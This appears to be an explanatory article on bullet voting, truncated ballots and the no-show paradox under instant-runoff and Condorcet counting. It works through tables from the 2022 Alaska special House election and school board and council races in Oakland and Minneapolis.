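# Bullet voting and abstention in instant-runoff and Condorcet elections

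## What happens to the candidates a voter leaves unranked

Bullet voting means ranking only one candidate on a ballot that has room for more. Abstention means not casting a ballot. Elections with ranked ballots, on which voters list candidates in order of preference, usually allow both, and also let voters rank all the candidates or only some of them. Any of these choices can change who wins. Whether a choice changes the winner, and whether the voter prefers the new winner, depends on the counting method.

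The two most relevant kinds of count are instant runoff and Condorcet methods. Instant runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, eliminates candidates one at a time and transfers their ballots to other candidates. San Francisco began using it in 2004, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023) traces its spread from there to Minneapolis, Oakland, New York City's primaries, Maine and Alaska. Condorcet methods, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French voting theorist, compare candidates two at a time. They are used mostly by private organisations. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), which Schulze still revises, lists more than 200 organisations that used his Condorcet method as of October 2026, with over four million members between them.

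### One electorate, two winners

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | A | C |
| 36 | C | B | A |

In the first round of instant runoff, A has 44 first choices, C has 36 and B has 20. Nobody has a majority, so B, who has the fewest, is eliminated. All 20 of B's ballots rank A next, so A beats C by 64 to 36. With more candidates, the same step repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

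In a Condorcet count, officials compare each pair of candidates, without rounds, by counting how many ballots place one above the other. B beats A by 56 to 44, because C's 36 supporters also prefer B to A. B beats C by 64 to 36. Because B beats every other candidate one-on-one, B is the Condorcet winner, and any Condorcet method elects B.

The two counts produce different winners from identical ballots because they use different parts of those ballots. B is the second choice of 80 voters, but instant runoff never uses those second choices because it eliminates B and keeps A and C until the final round.

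Something similar happened in August 2022, when Alaska held a special election for its seat in the US House. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots with write-in candidates removed. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810, so Begich went out. Of his ballots, 27,070 moved to Palin and 15,478 to Peltola. The other 11,262 ranked nobody else and moved nowhere. Peltola won by 91,277 to 86,044. Yet Begich beats Palin one-on-one by a wide margin, and he beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446. (Those last two figures come from adding up the paper's table of ballots; its text prints a larger gap.)

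### Cycles, and the size of a defeat

An election may have no Condorcet winner. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) reports that more voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon than the reverse, more preferred Gordon to Robin Worlobah, and more preferred Worlobah to Arab. This is called a cycle. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports another cycle in Oakland and describes it as a clearer example, because Minneapolis voters could rank only three of the five candidates and fuller ballots might have eliminated the cycle there.

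Every Condorcet method needs a rule for cycles. The simplest is minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst one-on-one defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so minimax elects that candidate whenever there is one. In *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, Holliday and Pacuit (2023) describe the minimax winner in other elections as the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, meaning the one who would need the fewest additional voters to become one.

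There are two common ways to measure the size of a defeat. The margin is the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side, while winning votes are the number on the winning side alone. The two measures can disagree about which defeat is smallest. In another example with 100 voters, 45 rank only X, 40 rank Y first, Z second and X third, and 15 rank Z first, X second and Y third.

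| Result | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X beats Y | 60 to 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Y beats Z | 40 to 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Z beats X | 55 to 45 | 10 | 55 |

Each candidate loses one pairwise contest, and the candidate with the smallest defeat wins. That is X if defeats are measured by margins, but Z if they are measured by winning votes, since only 40 voters preferred the candidate who beat Z.

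Margins and winning votes disagree here only because 45 ballots stop after X. That leaves 55 votes in the contest between Y and Z, so one side can win by a large margin without a large vote total. If every voter had ranked every candidate without ties, each contest would have drawn all *n* voters. A side that wins with *w* votes would then have a margin of 2*w* − *n*, which grows with *w*, so both measures would rank the defeats in the same order. The choice between them therefore matters only when voters leave candidates unranked or tied. Schulze makes the same point for a wider class of measures.

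The choice between margins and winning votes has mattered in real elections, but seldom. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) compares the two versions of minimax on several collections of ballots. In one collection of 458 elections, two had no Condorcet winner, and the versions disagreed on one of those two. In the Minneapolis race, margins pick Arab and winning votes pick Worlobah, who also won the actual instant-runoff count. In a 2007 council election in Glasgow's Govan ward, margins pick Dornan and winning votes pick Flanagan. Cycles are far more common in small online polls. In one collection, which averaged about 27 voters per poll, 6,050 of 22,477 polls had cycles, and the two versions chose different winners in 9 percent of those.

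### A partial abstention

All of this assumes an interpretation of blanks that the ballot paper doesn't specify. Under the usual interpretation, which Schulze gives, a voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and is indifferent among the unranked. The constitution of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, sets the same rule for its own votes, which use a Condorcet method and measure defeats by winning votes. Dickerson and colleagues call this the weak order model and add that American election offices apply it too, though not under that name.

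The rule has to be explicit because people interpret blanks differently. In the Debian mailing list thread *Our counting procedure* (2001), one contributor considered a ballot with only one option marked "as good as nothing" because it expressed no preference of one option over another. Steve Greenland replied that the unmarked options could just as well count as equally last. Debian's rule now follows Greenland's reading, so a bullet vote counts as a vote for the marked option over each of the others and expresses no preference among the rest.

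That is why "partial abstention" is a fair description. Return to the first electorate and let ten of A's 44 supporters stop after A.

| Contest | All 100 rank fully | Ten A voters rank only A | The same ten stay home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 44 to 56 | 44 to 56 | 34 to 56 |
| A against C | 64 to 36 | 64 to 36 | 54 to 36 |
| B against C | 64 to 36 | 54 to 36 | 54 to 36 |

Voters who rank only A count in full in A's contests against B and C, but have no effect on the contest between B and C. A voter who stays home affects none of the three contests, and neither does one who ranks all the candidates equal. Schulze observes that adding a ballot that ranks everyone equal cannot change the result under his method.

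The more candidates there are, the larger the share of pairwise contests a bullet voter abstains from. With *n* candidates there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and a voter who ranks *k* candidates abstains from (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)/2 of those pairs. A voter who ranks only one candidate therefore abstains from one of the three contests in a three-candidate race and 36 of the 45 in a ten-candidate race. Leaving off a single candidate has no effect because, as *Preferences on Ranked-Choice Ballots* (2023) points out, ranking all the others already puts that one last. Ranking two of three candidates, for example, is equivalent to ranking all three.

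In Alaska, the comparison between Begich and Peltola included 167,334 of the 188,571 voters. The other 21,237 ranked only Palin.

Under instant runoff, by contrast, a blank has no effect until every candidate the voter ranked has been eliminated, and then the ballot drops out of the count. Officials call such a ballot exhausted, or inactive. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) defines an exhausted ballot as one that ranks none of the candidates surviving in the final round. By that definition, a bullet vote for a finalist never exhausts. A's 44 supporters could all have ranked A alone without changing any figure in the instant-runoff count above. The 11,262 Alaskans who ranked only Begich had no part in choosing between Palin and Peltola. Because instant runoff requires a majority only of the ballots still active, Peltola won with 48.4 percent of the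 votes cast.

*What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?*, a report by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, treats exhausted ballots as unproblematic. It compares an exhausted ballot to a vote for a minor candidate in an ordinary election, or to a first-round vote by someone who skips the runoff. The second comparison is better, because an exhausted ballot has already counted in at least one round. If ten of B's 20 supporters rank only B, the final round is 54 to 36, just as it would be if those ten stayed home. But their ballots counted for B in the first round, and in a closer race they might have kept B in and eliminated someone else, changing who reached the final round. Unlike an absent voter, a bullet voter can influence the order of elimination for as long as their favourite remains in the count.

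### Why a ballot comes up short

Some elections do not allow voters to leave candidates unranked. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) gives the example of Australia, which does not count incomplete ballots in elections to its lower house, the House of Representatives. Where the law allows incomplete ballots, a voter may leave candidates unranked for at least four reasons, and the ballot looks the same in each case.

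The voter may be indifferent among the remaining candidates, perhaps because they all look equally bad or the voter has never heard of them. The standard reading of a blank is then correct, and the count loses no information about the voter's preferences.

A voter may also have a preference among the remaining candidates but see no point in recording it. Otis and Zawora, in *Rate of “Bullet Voting” Depends on Candidate Strength*, suggest that supporters of a front-runner may use fewer rankings because they expect their later choices never to be counted. That reasoning is sound under instant runoff if the favourite is never eliminated, but it is mistaken under a Condorcet count, where the second choices of A's 44 supporters all count for B against C, however well A is doing.

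Some voters leave candidates unranked because the law limits how many they may rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City five, regardless of how many are running. *Slate Size, Policy Caps, and Ballot Completion in Ranked-Choice Elections*, a conference paper on New York's Democratic primaries, found a clear kink in ballot completion at the five-candidate cap, which suggests that the cap shapes how people fill in their ballots. A limit alone can change who wins. Dickerson and colleagues construct 500 ballots over four candidates on which instant runoff elects B if voters may rank one candidate, D if they may rank two, and A if they may rank three. With two rankings, D beats A by 173 to 172 in the last round. With three, the ballots of 137 B supporters whose second choice has already been eliminated go to A, their third choice, and A wins by 309 to 191. Limits may also change whom people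 list, since a voter who prefers outsiders but has only three rankings has reason to save one for a candidate who can win. Scottish council elections have no such cap, so the many short ballots there are voluntary.

The remaining explanation is strategy. In the strict sense, a voter truncates a ballot by leaving off lower choices they do have, and a strategic voter does this in the hope of a better result. Many authors, including McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, call any incomplete ballot truncated, whatever the motive. The older names for the bullet vote, "plumping" and "single-shot voting", are used mostly for elections that fill several seats at once. In such an election, a voter with three votes plumps by giving one to a favourite and leaving the other two unused, so as not to help the favourite's rivals.

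Graham-Squire and McCune call it a truncation paradox when some voters get a result they prefer by ranking fewer candidates, and a no-show paradox when they get one by not voting. They treat the second as an extreme case of the first. Neither definition requires voters to have intended the effect. A voter who ranks only one candidate out of boredom can gain or lose as much as one who planned it.

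Mistakes also shorten ballots. Most American election offices cut a ballot off where the voter gives two candidates the same rank, though most allow a skipped rank and move the next choice up. According to Dickerson and colleagues, a few ignore everything after two skipped ranks in a row. Debian's constitution lets voters rank options equally, so ties don't shorten their ballots.

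## The view that instant runoff gives no reason to bullet vote

Supporters of instant runoff argue that ranking a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice, so voters have no reason to leave a real second choice off the ballot. FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* describes instant runoff as immune to bullet voting, which it defines as insincerely marking a single candidate to improve that candidate's chance of winning.

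The claim rests on later-no-harm, a property that the mathematician Douglas Woodall formulated for comparing election rules. *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (Woodall 1997) defines it to mean that adding a lower choice to a ballot cannot reduce the chance of winning for any candidate already listed there. The paper also defines a companion property, later-no-help, which means that the addition cannot raise that chance.

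FairVote cares mostly about later-no-harm. According to its *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice*, people new to ranked ballots often worry most that their second choice will defeat their first, so voters need to hear that a later choice "will never hurt your first choice."

### Why a lower choice cannot affect a higher one

Both properties follow from how instant runoff counts ballots. In each round, a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked candidate still in the race. We can compare two versions of a ballot that ranks A first, one that stops there and one that continues to B, while keeping every other ballot the same.

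1. In the first round, both versions count for A. All the candidates have the same totals in both counts, so the same candidate goes out.
2. If A survives, both versions count for A again in the next round. The totals match again, and again the same candidate goes out. This repeats for as long as A is in the race.
3. So A either wins both counts or goes out of both in the same round. The two versions differ only after A has gone out, when nothing can bring A back.

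Adding B below A therefore cannot make A lose (later-no-harm) or make A win (later-no-help). The argument also holds if there is a tie, because A's chance of surviving it is the same with or without B on the ballot.

The proof does not require A to be the voter's first choice. While a candidate remains in the race, the ballot counts either for that candidate or for someone ranked higher, so the names further down have no effect. Lieberman and Jones (2026) prove this general version in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* for the single transferable vote, which becomes instant runoff when there is one seat to fill. The proof also works for any number of ballots at once, so a campaign that persuades ten thousand supporters to rank only its candidate does not help that candidate.

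Lieberman and Jones point out that voters have a reason to shorten their ballots when a count fails later-no-harm. If it fails later-no-help, voters have a reason to pad their ballots, for example by listing candidates they don't care about above a dangerous rival. Instant runoff satisfies both properties, so neither shortening nor padding a ballot can help a voter's favourite.

### With three candidates, a full ranking is never worse

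Later-no-harm protects a voter's favourite, but voters may also care who wins if their favourite loses. With three candidates, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C provably does at least as well by ranking all three as by ranking A alone, whatever everyone else does.

Both ballots count for A in the first round, so the same candidate goes out whichever one the voter casts. That leaves three cases.

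| Out first | Final round | Ballot ranking only A | Ballot ranking A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | A against C | Counts for A | Counts for A |
| C | A against B | Counts for A | Counts for A |
| A | B against C | Counts for nobody | Counts for B |

The two ballots have different effects only if A is eliminated first. The full ranking then adds one vote for B in the contest between B and C. That vote can break a tie in B's favour or turn a one-vote defeat into a tie, and it cannot make B lose. Since the voter prefers B to C, the full ranking sometimes helps and never hurts, which means it weakly dominates the bullet vote. The same holds for a group of voters who share this ranking and act together.

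Kamwa and Moyouwou (2019), in *Susceptibility to Manipulation by Sincere Truncation*, reach a similar result for plurality runoff, in which the top two candidates from the first round meet in a second. They list it among the few rules free of the truncation paradox. In their model, however, voters who shorten their first ballot still vote in the second round, so a bullet vote has no effect. Instant runoff has no second ballot, and a bullet vote can change the winner, though with three candidates it can only produce a winner the voter likes less.

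### What a bullet vote costs

A bullet vote does the voter no harm if their favourite reaches the final round. In its analysis of the Alaska ballots, FairVote says that supporters of a front-runner probably won't need backup choices. If the favourite is eliminated earlier, the voter has no say in the final round.

Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, gives another way to see what a bullet voter gives up. Suppose a ballot that ranks only A is replaced by half a ballot for A, B, C and half a ballot for A, C, B. Once A is out, B and C each gain half a vote, which changes neither the gap between them nor the winner. A bullet voter who prefers B to C has in effect split a vote evenly between them.

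A group can lose an election by bullet voting. Suppose 38 voters rank A first, 42 rank C first and 20 rank B first, and all of B's supporters prefer A to C. If they all rank A second, A wins the final round by 58 to 42. If 17 of them rank only B, their least favorite candidate, C, wins by 42 to 41.

Before Alaska's special House election of August 2022, Donald Trump reportedly told Sarah Palin's supporters "to pick only one" candidate. A post on Election Law Blog called this obviously bad advice for anyone who cared which party won if Palin didn't, because ranking only Palin wouldn't help her and her supporters would lose their say in who won instead. It also warned that missing second choices could give the seat to the Democrat, Mary Peltola.

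That could have happened only if Palin had come third. She came second, so her supporters' second choices were never counted, and those who ranked only Palin lost nothing by ranking no one else. Even if Palin had been eliminated first, Nick Begich would have beaten Peltola without their votes.

The 11,262 voters who ranked only Begich gave up their say between Peltola and Palin once Begich was eliminated. Peltola then beat Palin by 5,233 votes. For Palin to win, about 73 percent of these voters would have had to choose her over Peltola. Among the Begich voters who did choose between the two, 64 percent picked Palin. At that rate, Peltola would still have won by a little over 2,000 votes.

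Advocates present all this as a reason to rank more candidates. FairVote's *Ranked choice voting FAQ* estimates that ranked-choice voting increases the number of ballots that count between the two finalists by 17 percent on average, and by 30 percent in contests that go beyond first choices. It also says that voters need not rank anyone they don't support. This is consistent with the advice to rank more candidates, because a voter with no preference among the remaining candidates loses nothing by stopping there.

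### Methods in which a second choice counts against the first

FairVote makes its case largely by comparing instant runoff with other voting methods. Under approval voting, voters mark as many candidates as they like and the one with the most marks wins. A mark for a second choice counts as much as a mark for the favourite, so it can defeat the favourite. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* argues that this flaw outweighs all others, because voters who mark only their favourite gain an advantage over those who follow the ballot instructions. The group's archive also includes a similar argument from a Vermont commission. The FairVote page says that the "smart" voter with a strong favourite will bullet vote under approval voting, and also under Bucklin voting, which adds in lower choices when nobody has a majority of first choices.

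FairVote's main example is an online presidential primary that the Independent Party of Oregon held by approval voting in 2016. The 1,549 voters cast 2,146 votes, and the party reported that more than 70 percent of them marked only one candidate. Bernie Sanders beat Donald Trump by 19 votes, and 24 people had marked both. Nobody knows how many of those 24 preferred Trump, but if 20 did, Trump would have won had those 20 not marked Sanders.

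FairVote contrasts this with American mayoral elections under ranked-choice voting, in which it says nearly nine in ten voters rank a second choice when several candidates compete. The comparison fits FairVote's argument but doesn't establish the voters' motives. On an approval ballot, voters mark the candidates they support, and a voter may support only one but still prefer some of the others to the rest. The Oregon party also asked voters about five proposals on government transparency, and they marked nearly four on average. FairVote takes this as evidence that people mark more options when a second choice can't hurt the first. But the proposals weren't competing for a single office, so voters also had less reason to choose between them.

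The arithmetic is clearer for the Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second when there are three candidates. In an example from Kamwa and Moyouwou with 45 voters, A has 47 points, B has 46 and C has 42. Seven voters rank B first and A second. If two of them leave A off, A drops to 45 and B wins. Kamwa and Moyouwou calculate that some voters could gain by shortening their ballots in 37 percent of three-candidate Borda elections, assuming a very large electorate in which every split of voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. Real electorates don't follow that assumption, so the figure is better for comparing rules than for predicting elections.

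The Borda example assumes that unranked candidates get no points. Lieberman and Jones also consider a version that scores every unranked candidate as if they came next on the ballot. The two voters who leave A off would then still give A a point each, and A would still win. Like instant runoff, this version satisfies later-no-harm, but unlike instant runoff it fails later-no-help, so voters can gain by adding names instead of removing them.

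FairVote has criticized Condorcet methods less severely. Its critique of approval voting included them among the methods worth considering for public office because they violate later-no-harm "only indirectly". The harm is indirect because ranking B second, behind A, doesn't affect A's own one-on-one contests. It can hurt A only by improving B's result against some other candidate. But Woodall proved that every Condorcet method violates later-no-harm in some elections, and in a later comparison FairVote described Condorcet methods as vulnerable to burying, which means ranking a rival insincerely low.

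### Where the argument stops

FairVote's claim of immunity is correct for bullet voting as FairVote defines it, because leaving lower choices off a ballot cannot help the candidate ranked first. This doesn't mean that a full, sincere ranking is always a voter's best choice.

The proofs compare ballots with the same first choice, so they don't cover a voter who would do better by putting someone else first. In the 100-voter example from the previous section, A wins, although C's 36 supporters all prefer B to A. If nine of them move B to the top, C has 27 first choices and B has 29. C is then eliminated, and B beats A by 56 to 44. FairVote calls this strategy compromising and accepts that instant runoff is sometimes vulnerable to it, though rarely. It relies on the work of the economist James Green-Armytage, who simulated elections under eight rules in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013)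 and found instant runoff, under its older name of Hare, the least vulnerable to strategic voting in general.

The proofs also do not show that voting is always better than staying home. They rely on both ballots producing the same first-round totals, and an absent voter changes those totals. A vote for A may keep A in the race and eliminate a candidate who would have done better in the final round. Instant runoff cannot avoid this possibility. Woodall proved that no rule can combine later-no-harm, later-no-help and participation with a basic majority requirement. That requirement says that if more than half the voters rank one group of candidates above everyone else, someone from that group wins. Instant runoff meets it and has both "later" properties, so it must fail participation.

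This also explains an apparent conflict over the term "truncation paradox". Graham-Squire and McCune treat staying home as the extreme case of shortening a ballot. By that definition, the paradox can occur in three-candidate instant runoff, even though no voter in such an election can gain by listing only their first choice instead of their full sincere ranking.

The three-candidate proof doesn't extend to four candidates. Three remain after the voter's favourite is eliminated, and a vote for the voter's second choice may then eliminate their third choice, who had a better chance of beating the fourth. Later-no-harm still holds, since the favourite had already lost.

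People also disagree about whether later-no-harm is worth having. Woodall reported in 1994 that supporters of the single transferable vote usually thought it very important, but that the philosopher Michael Dummett had called it "quite unreasonable". The objection has some force in the 100-voter example. A's 44 supporters can safely rank B second because the count never reaches that part of their ballots, but for the same reason their support for B over C does not help B stay in the race.

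In *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, Woodall (1996) proposes a method called Descending Acquiescing Coalitions and prefers it to instant runoff for filling a single seat, even though it fails later-no-harm. The method gains five other properties, including participation. In one of Woodall's examples, 11 voters rank A and then B, 7 rank only B, and 12 rank only C. The new method elects B, but if B's seven supporters add C as a second choice, it elects C. Instant runoff elects C either way.

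## The view that instant runoff can reward a shorter ballot or none

*Paradoxes of Preferential Voting*, a 1983 article by Peter Fishburn of Bell Laboratories and the political scientist Steven Brams, includes a story about two voters whose car breaks down on the way to an instant-runoff election. As Holliday and Pacuit (2021) retell it in *Split Cycle*, the two later realise that their least favourite candidate would have won if they had voted. Fishburn and Brams named this the no-show paradox.

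Nine other voters are enough to reproduce it.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

A has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. Both of A's ballots pass to B, who beats C by 5 to 4. Now suppose two more voters arrive who prefer A to B and B to C. A and C have four first choices each and B has three, so B is eliminated instead. B's ballots pass to C, who beats A by 7 to 4. The two voters get their third choice, C, when their second choice, B, would have won if they had stayed home.

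Their votes only helped A take B's place in the final round, which B could have won and A couldn't.

Marking only A wouldn't have helped the two voters, since with three candidates a bullet vote never does better than a full sincere ranking. They could have gained only by abstaining or by ranking someone other than A first.

### Why staying home is never the only remedy

Under instant runoff, turning out can't hurt a voter's first choice, a property Holliday and Pacuit call positive involvement. Suppose X wins without certain voters, and those voters then turn up and rank X first. While X is in the race, their ballots count only for X. X was never in last place before, so the extra ballots can't put X there, and the other candidates are eliminated in the same order as before, which leaves X the winner.

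The same argument shows that abstaining is never the only way to get the better result. If X would win with some voters staying home, X would also win if they voted and ranked X first. In the example, if the two late arrivals had ranked B first, B would have had five first choices, A would have been eliminated, and B would have beaten C by 7 to 4.

The no-show paradox is a weak argument for abstaining, though it counts more strongly against the assumption that a sincere ballot is always at least as good as no ballot.

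### When ranking a second choice backfires

With four candidates, a bullet vote can also improve the result. Suppose 85 voters have these preferences.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | C | D | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |
| 18 | C | D | B | A |
| 35 | D | C | B | A |

A has only six first choices and is eliminated immediately, however A's supporters rank the other candidates, but those rankings affect the next round.

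| Second-round totals | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's six supporters rank everyone | 26 | 24 | 35 |
| A's six supporters mark only A | 20 | 24 | 35 |

If the six rank everyone, C is eliminated. Eighteen of C's ballots pass to D and six to B, and D wins by 53 to 32. If the six mark only A, B is eliminated instead, all 20 of B's ballots pass to C, and C wins by 44 to 35. The six prefer C to D, so the bullet vote gives them a better result.

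Later-no-harm still holds, since A loses either way. The six voters' second choices hurt them by keeping B in the race instead of C. B loses to D, but C would beat D by 50 to 35 if every voter ranked all the candidates. Three of the six could change the result by marking only A, because B would then have 23 votes to C's 24. Staying home would also work, since a ballot marked only for A helps no other candidate.

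The six could also write A first and C second, but as blanks are usually read, that ballot ranks C above B, which isn't their real preference. A bullet vote elects the same winner without stating a false preference.

In a survey of alternatives to plurality voting, Brams and Fishburn give a smaller example with 21 voters: seven rank the candidates A, B, C, D, six rank them B, A, C, D, five rank them C, B, A, D, and three rank them D, C, B, A. With full rankings, D goes out first, and D's three ballots transfer to C, which puts C ahead of B. B goes out next, and A beats C by 13 to 8. If D's three supporters rank only D, C goes out after D, and B, whom they prefer to A, beats A by 11 to 7.

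Brams and Fishburn disputed a mathematical society's claim that "there is no tactical advantage to be gained by marking few candidates". They accepted that ranking a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice, but concluded that it is not always rational for voters to rank every candidate they have a preference about.

Ranking everyone is often the better choice, though, as a small change to the 85-voter example shows. Suppose 11 of the 18 people who rank C, D, B, A prefer B to D instead. If A's six supporters rank everyone, C is still eliminated second, but B then beats D by 43 to 42, and the six get their second choice. If they mark only A, C wins as before, and they get their third choice. To know whether marking only A would help, they would have to know how other voters rank B and D, and which of B and C is about to be eliminated.

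### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska's special election for the US House had only three candidates, so a voter with a full ranking couldn't have gained by shortening the ballot but could have gained by staying home. In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) describe it as the first documented no-show paradox in an American ranked-choice election. The ballots below come from their later study of 182 elections.

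| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27,070 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 15,478 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
| 11,262 | Begich | – | – |
| 34,078 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 3,659 | Palin | Peltola | Begich |
| 21,237 | Palin | – | – |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 4,647 | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
| 23,733 | Peltola | – | – |

The 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third helped Palin finish 5,164 votes ahead of Begich in the first round. Begich was eliminated, and Palin then lost to Peltola, those voters' last choice. Begich would have beaten Peltola, and any Condorcet method would have elected him from the same ballots.

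If at least 5,165 of these voters had stayed home, Palin would have fallen behind Begich, and he would have faced Peltola in the final round without the missing voters' support. Begich led Peltola one-on-one by 8,442 votes on the full set of ballots, so he could have lost up to 8,441 votes and still won.

| What Palin–Begich–Peltola voters do | Palin, first round | Begich, first round | Final round |
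| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All vote as they did | 58,974 | 53,810 | Peltola 91,265, Palin 86,044 |
| Any number mark only Palin | 58,974 | 53,810 | Peltola 91,265, Palin 86,044 |
| 5,165 stay home | 53,809 | 53,810 | Begich 82,723, Peltola 79,446 |
| 8,441 stay home | 50,533 | 53,810 | Begich 79,447, Peltola 79,446 |
| 9,000 stay home | 49,974 | 53,810 | Peltola 79,446, Begich 78,888 |
| 2,583 rank Begich first | 56,391 | 56,393 | Begich 87,888, Peltola 79,446 |

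These figures again come from adding up the ballots, because the larger lead for Begich printed in the later study's text would wrongly raise the upper limit to 13,493. The text also gives Peltola twelve more first choices than the table does, which would make her final total 91,277 instead of the 91,265 used here. The 2022 paper uses slightly different ballot counts, chosen to match the totals that Alaska's election office published. Those counts give a range of 5,164 to 8,407.

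The same test works for any three-candidate race in which a group's second choice goes out first and its favourite then loses to its last choice. Let *f* and *s* be the first-choice totals of the favourite and the second choice, and let *m* be the margin by which the second choice beats the last choice one-on-one. If *x* members of the group stay home, they get their second choice when

*f* − *s* < *x* < *m*.

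In Alaska, *f* − *s* was 5,164 and *m* was 8,442. If *m* is no bigger than *f* − *s*, or the group is too small, staying home can't help.

The candidate eliminated first also needs a fair amount of support. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, put the minimum at one-sixth of first choices. Suppose this candidate, the abstaining voters' second choice, starts with *s* votes. Once the favourite has dropped below *s* votes, the second choice has fewer than 2*s* in the final round. The second choice wins that round, so the last choice must have started with fewer than 2*s*. In the original final round, the last choice gained at most *s* votes from the eliminated candidate and beat the favourite, so the favourite started with fewer than 3*s*. First choices therefore total fewer than 6*s*. Begich had 28.5 percent, well above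 the minimum.

Bullet voting for Palin would have changed nothing. Putting Begich first would have worked, and would have taken half as many people as staying home. Each switch takes a vote from Palin and gives one to Begich, so 2,583 switches close a gap of 5,164. Any larger number of switches would also have worked, up to all 34,078 voters, in which case Begich would have won by 8,442 votes. If all of them had stayed home instead, Peltola would have beaten him by 79,446 to 53,810.

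Begich would also have won if 5,165 or more of the 21,237 people who ranked only Palin had stayed home. He would not have lost any votes against Peltola, because none of these ballots ranked him. The ballots don't show whether these voters preferred Begich to Peltola, so the result can't be called a paradox from the ballots alone.

### Oakland, November 2022

Three months later, a school board race in Oakland came close to a no-show paradox. Nick Resnick had 10,015 first choices, Mike Hutchinson 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo 8,190. Manigo was eliminated, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. If 38 more voters had turned out and ranked Manigo first, Hutchinson would have been eliminated instead.

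If 38 more people had voted, all preferring Manigo to Hutchinson and Hutchinson to Resnick, Manigo would have passed Hutchinson, who would have been eliminated. Resnick led Manigo by 599 votes one-on-one, so he would have won the final round if fewer than 599 such voters were added. McCune and Wilson calculate that anywhere from 38 to 598 of them would have elected Resnick, the candidate they liked least. As in the story of the broken-down car, if 38 such people in the district didn't vote, they got a better result than if they all had.

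The more familiar version of the paradox also appeared in Oakland for a few weeks, because of a counting error. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* describes how the county's software left a few ballots out of the first round because their first ranking was blank or named a write-in candidate, though it included them in the final-round totals. That put Hutchinson on 8,112 votes and Manigo on 8,153, so Hutchinson was eliminated. Resnick then beat Manigo and took office. In that count, 42 voters who ranked Manigo, Hutchinson and Resnick in that order could have elected Hutchinson by not voting. The corrected count removed the paradox and gave Hutchinson the seat.

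It can take many more extra voters than in Oakland to elect those voters' last choice. McCune and Wilson also describe a 2023 council race in Minneapolis's eighth ward, where Andrea Jenkins beat Soren Stevenson by 3,894 to 3,856 after Terry White was eliminated with 668 votes. Electing Stevenson by adding voters who ranked him last would take at least 2,924 more people who ranked White first and Jenkins second, more than four times White's actual vote. The arithmetic is the same as in Oakland, but it's hard to imagine a turnout drive having this effect by mistake.

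### Whether voters could have known

The usual reply is that no voter could have used this. An Alaskan who planned to stay home to help Begich needed to know that Palin would finish ahead of him and lose to Peltola, and that Begich would beat Peltola. Between 5,164 and 8,440 like-minded people also had to stay home. That range spans 1.7 percent of the electorate, which is less than the usual margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people.

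The polls got part of this right. The Juneau Empire reported on a survey of 1,201 likely voters in early July that gave Peltola a slight lead over Palin head to head. KCAW's *Statewide opinion poll shows Palin sinking in race for Congress* (2022) reported a poll in which Begich won the final round with 57 percent after Palin was eliminated. But that poll had Palin one point behind Begich in the first round, and a later one, in Must Read Alaska's *New poll shows Nick Begich beats Democrat Mary Peltola*, had her trailing him 29.4 percent to 29.6. The Cook Political Report's *August 16 Primary Preview* described the contest between the two Republicans as close.

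A Palin supporter who believed these polls would have expected her to be eliminated first and their own vote to transfer to Begich, who would then win. A full sincere ranking was the right ballot under that forecast, but the forecast reversed the elimination order, and that error alone made the advice wrong.

Better polling might not have shown who would win. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, Rosenman and Liang (2026) simulated polls by drawing at random from the actual Alaska ballots. The simulated respondents couldn't lie, change their minds or refuse to answer, so chance was the only source of error. In a race between only Peltola and Palin, about one in six such polls of 1,000 people would still have failed to show Peltola ahead. Palin's first-round lead over Begich was about as small as Peltola's lead over Palin. Rosenman and Liang also calculated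 a standard 95 percent confidence region for the five margins that can decide a three-candidate race. With 1,400 respondents, the region left all three candidates as possible winners in about 97 percent of the simulated polls, though this method is cautious because the region has to cover all five margins at once.

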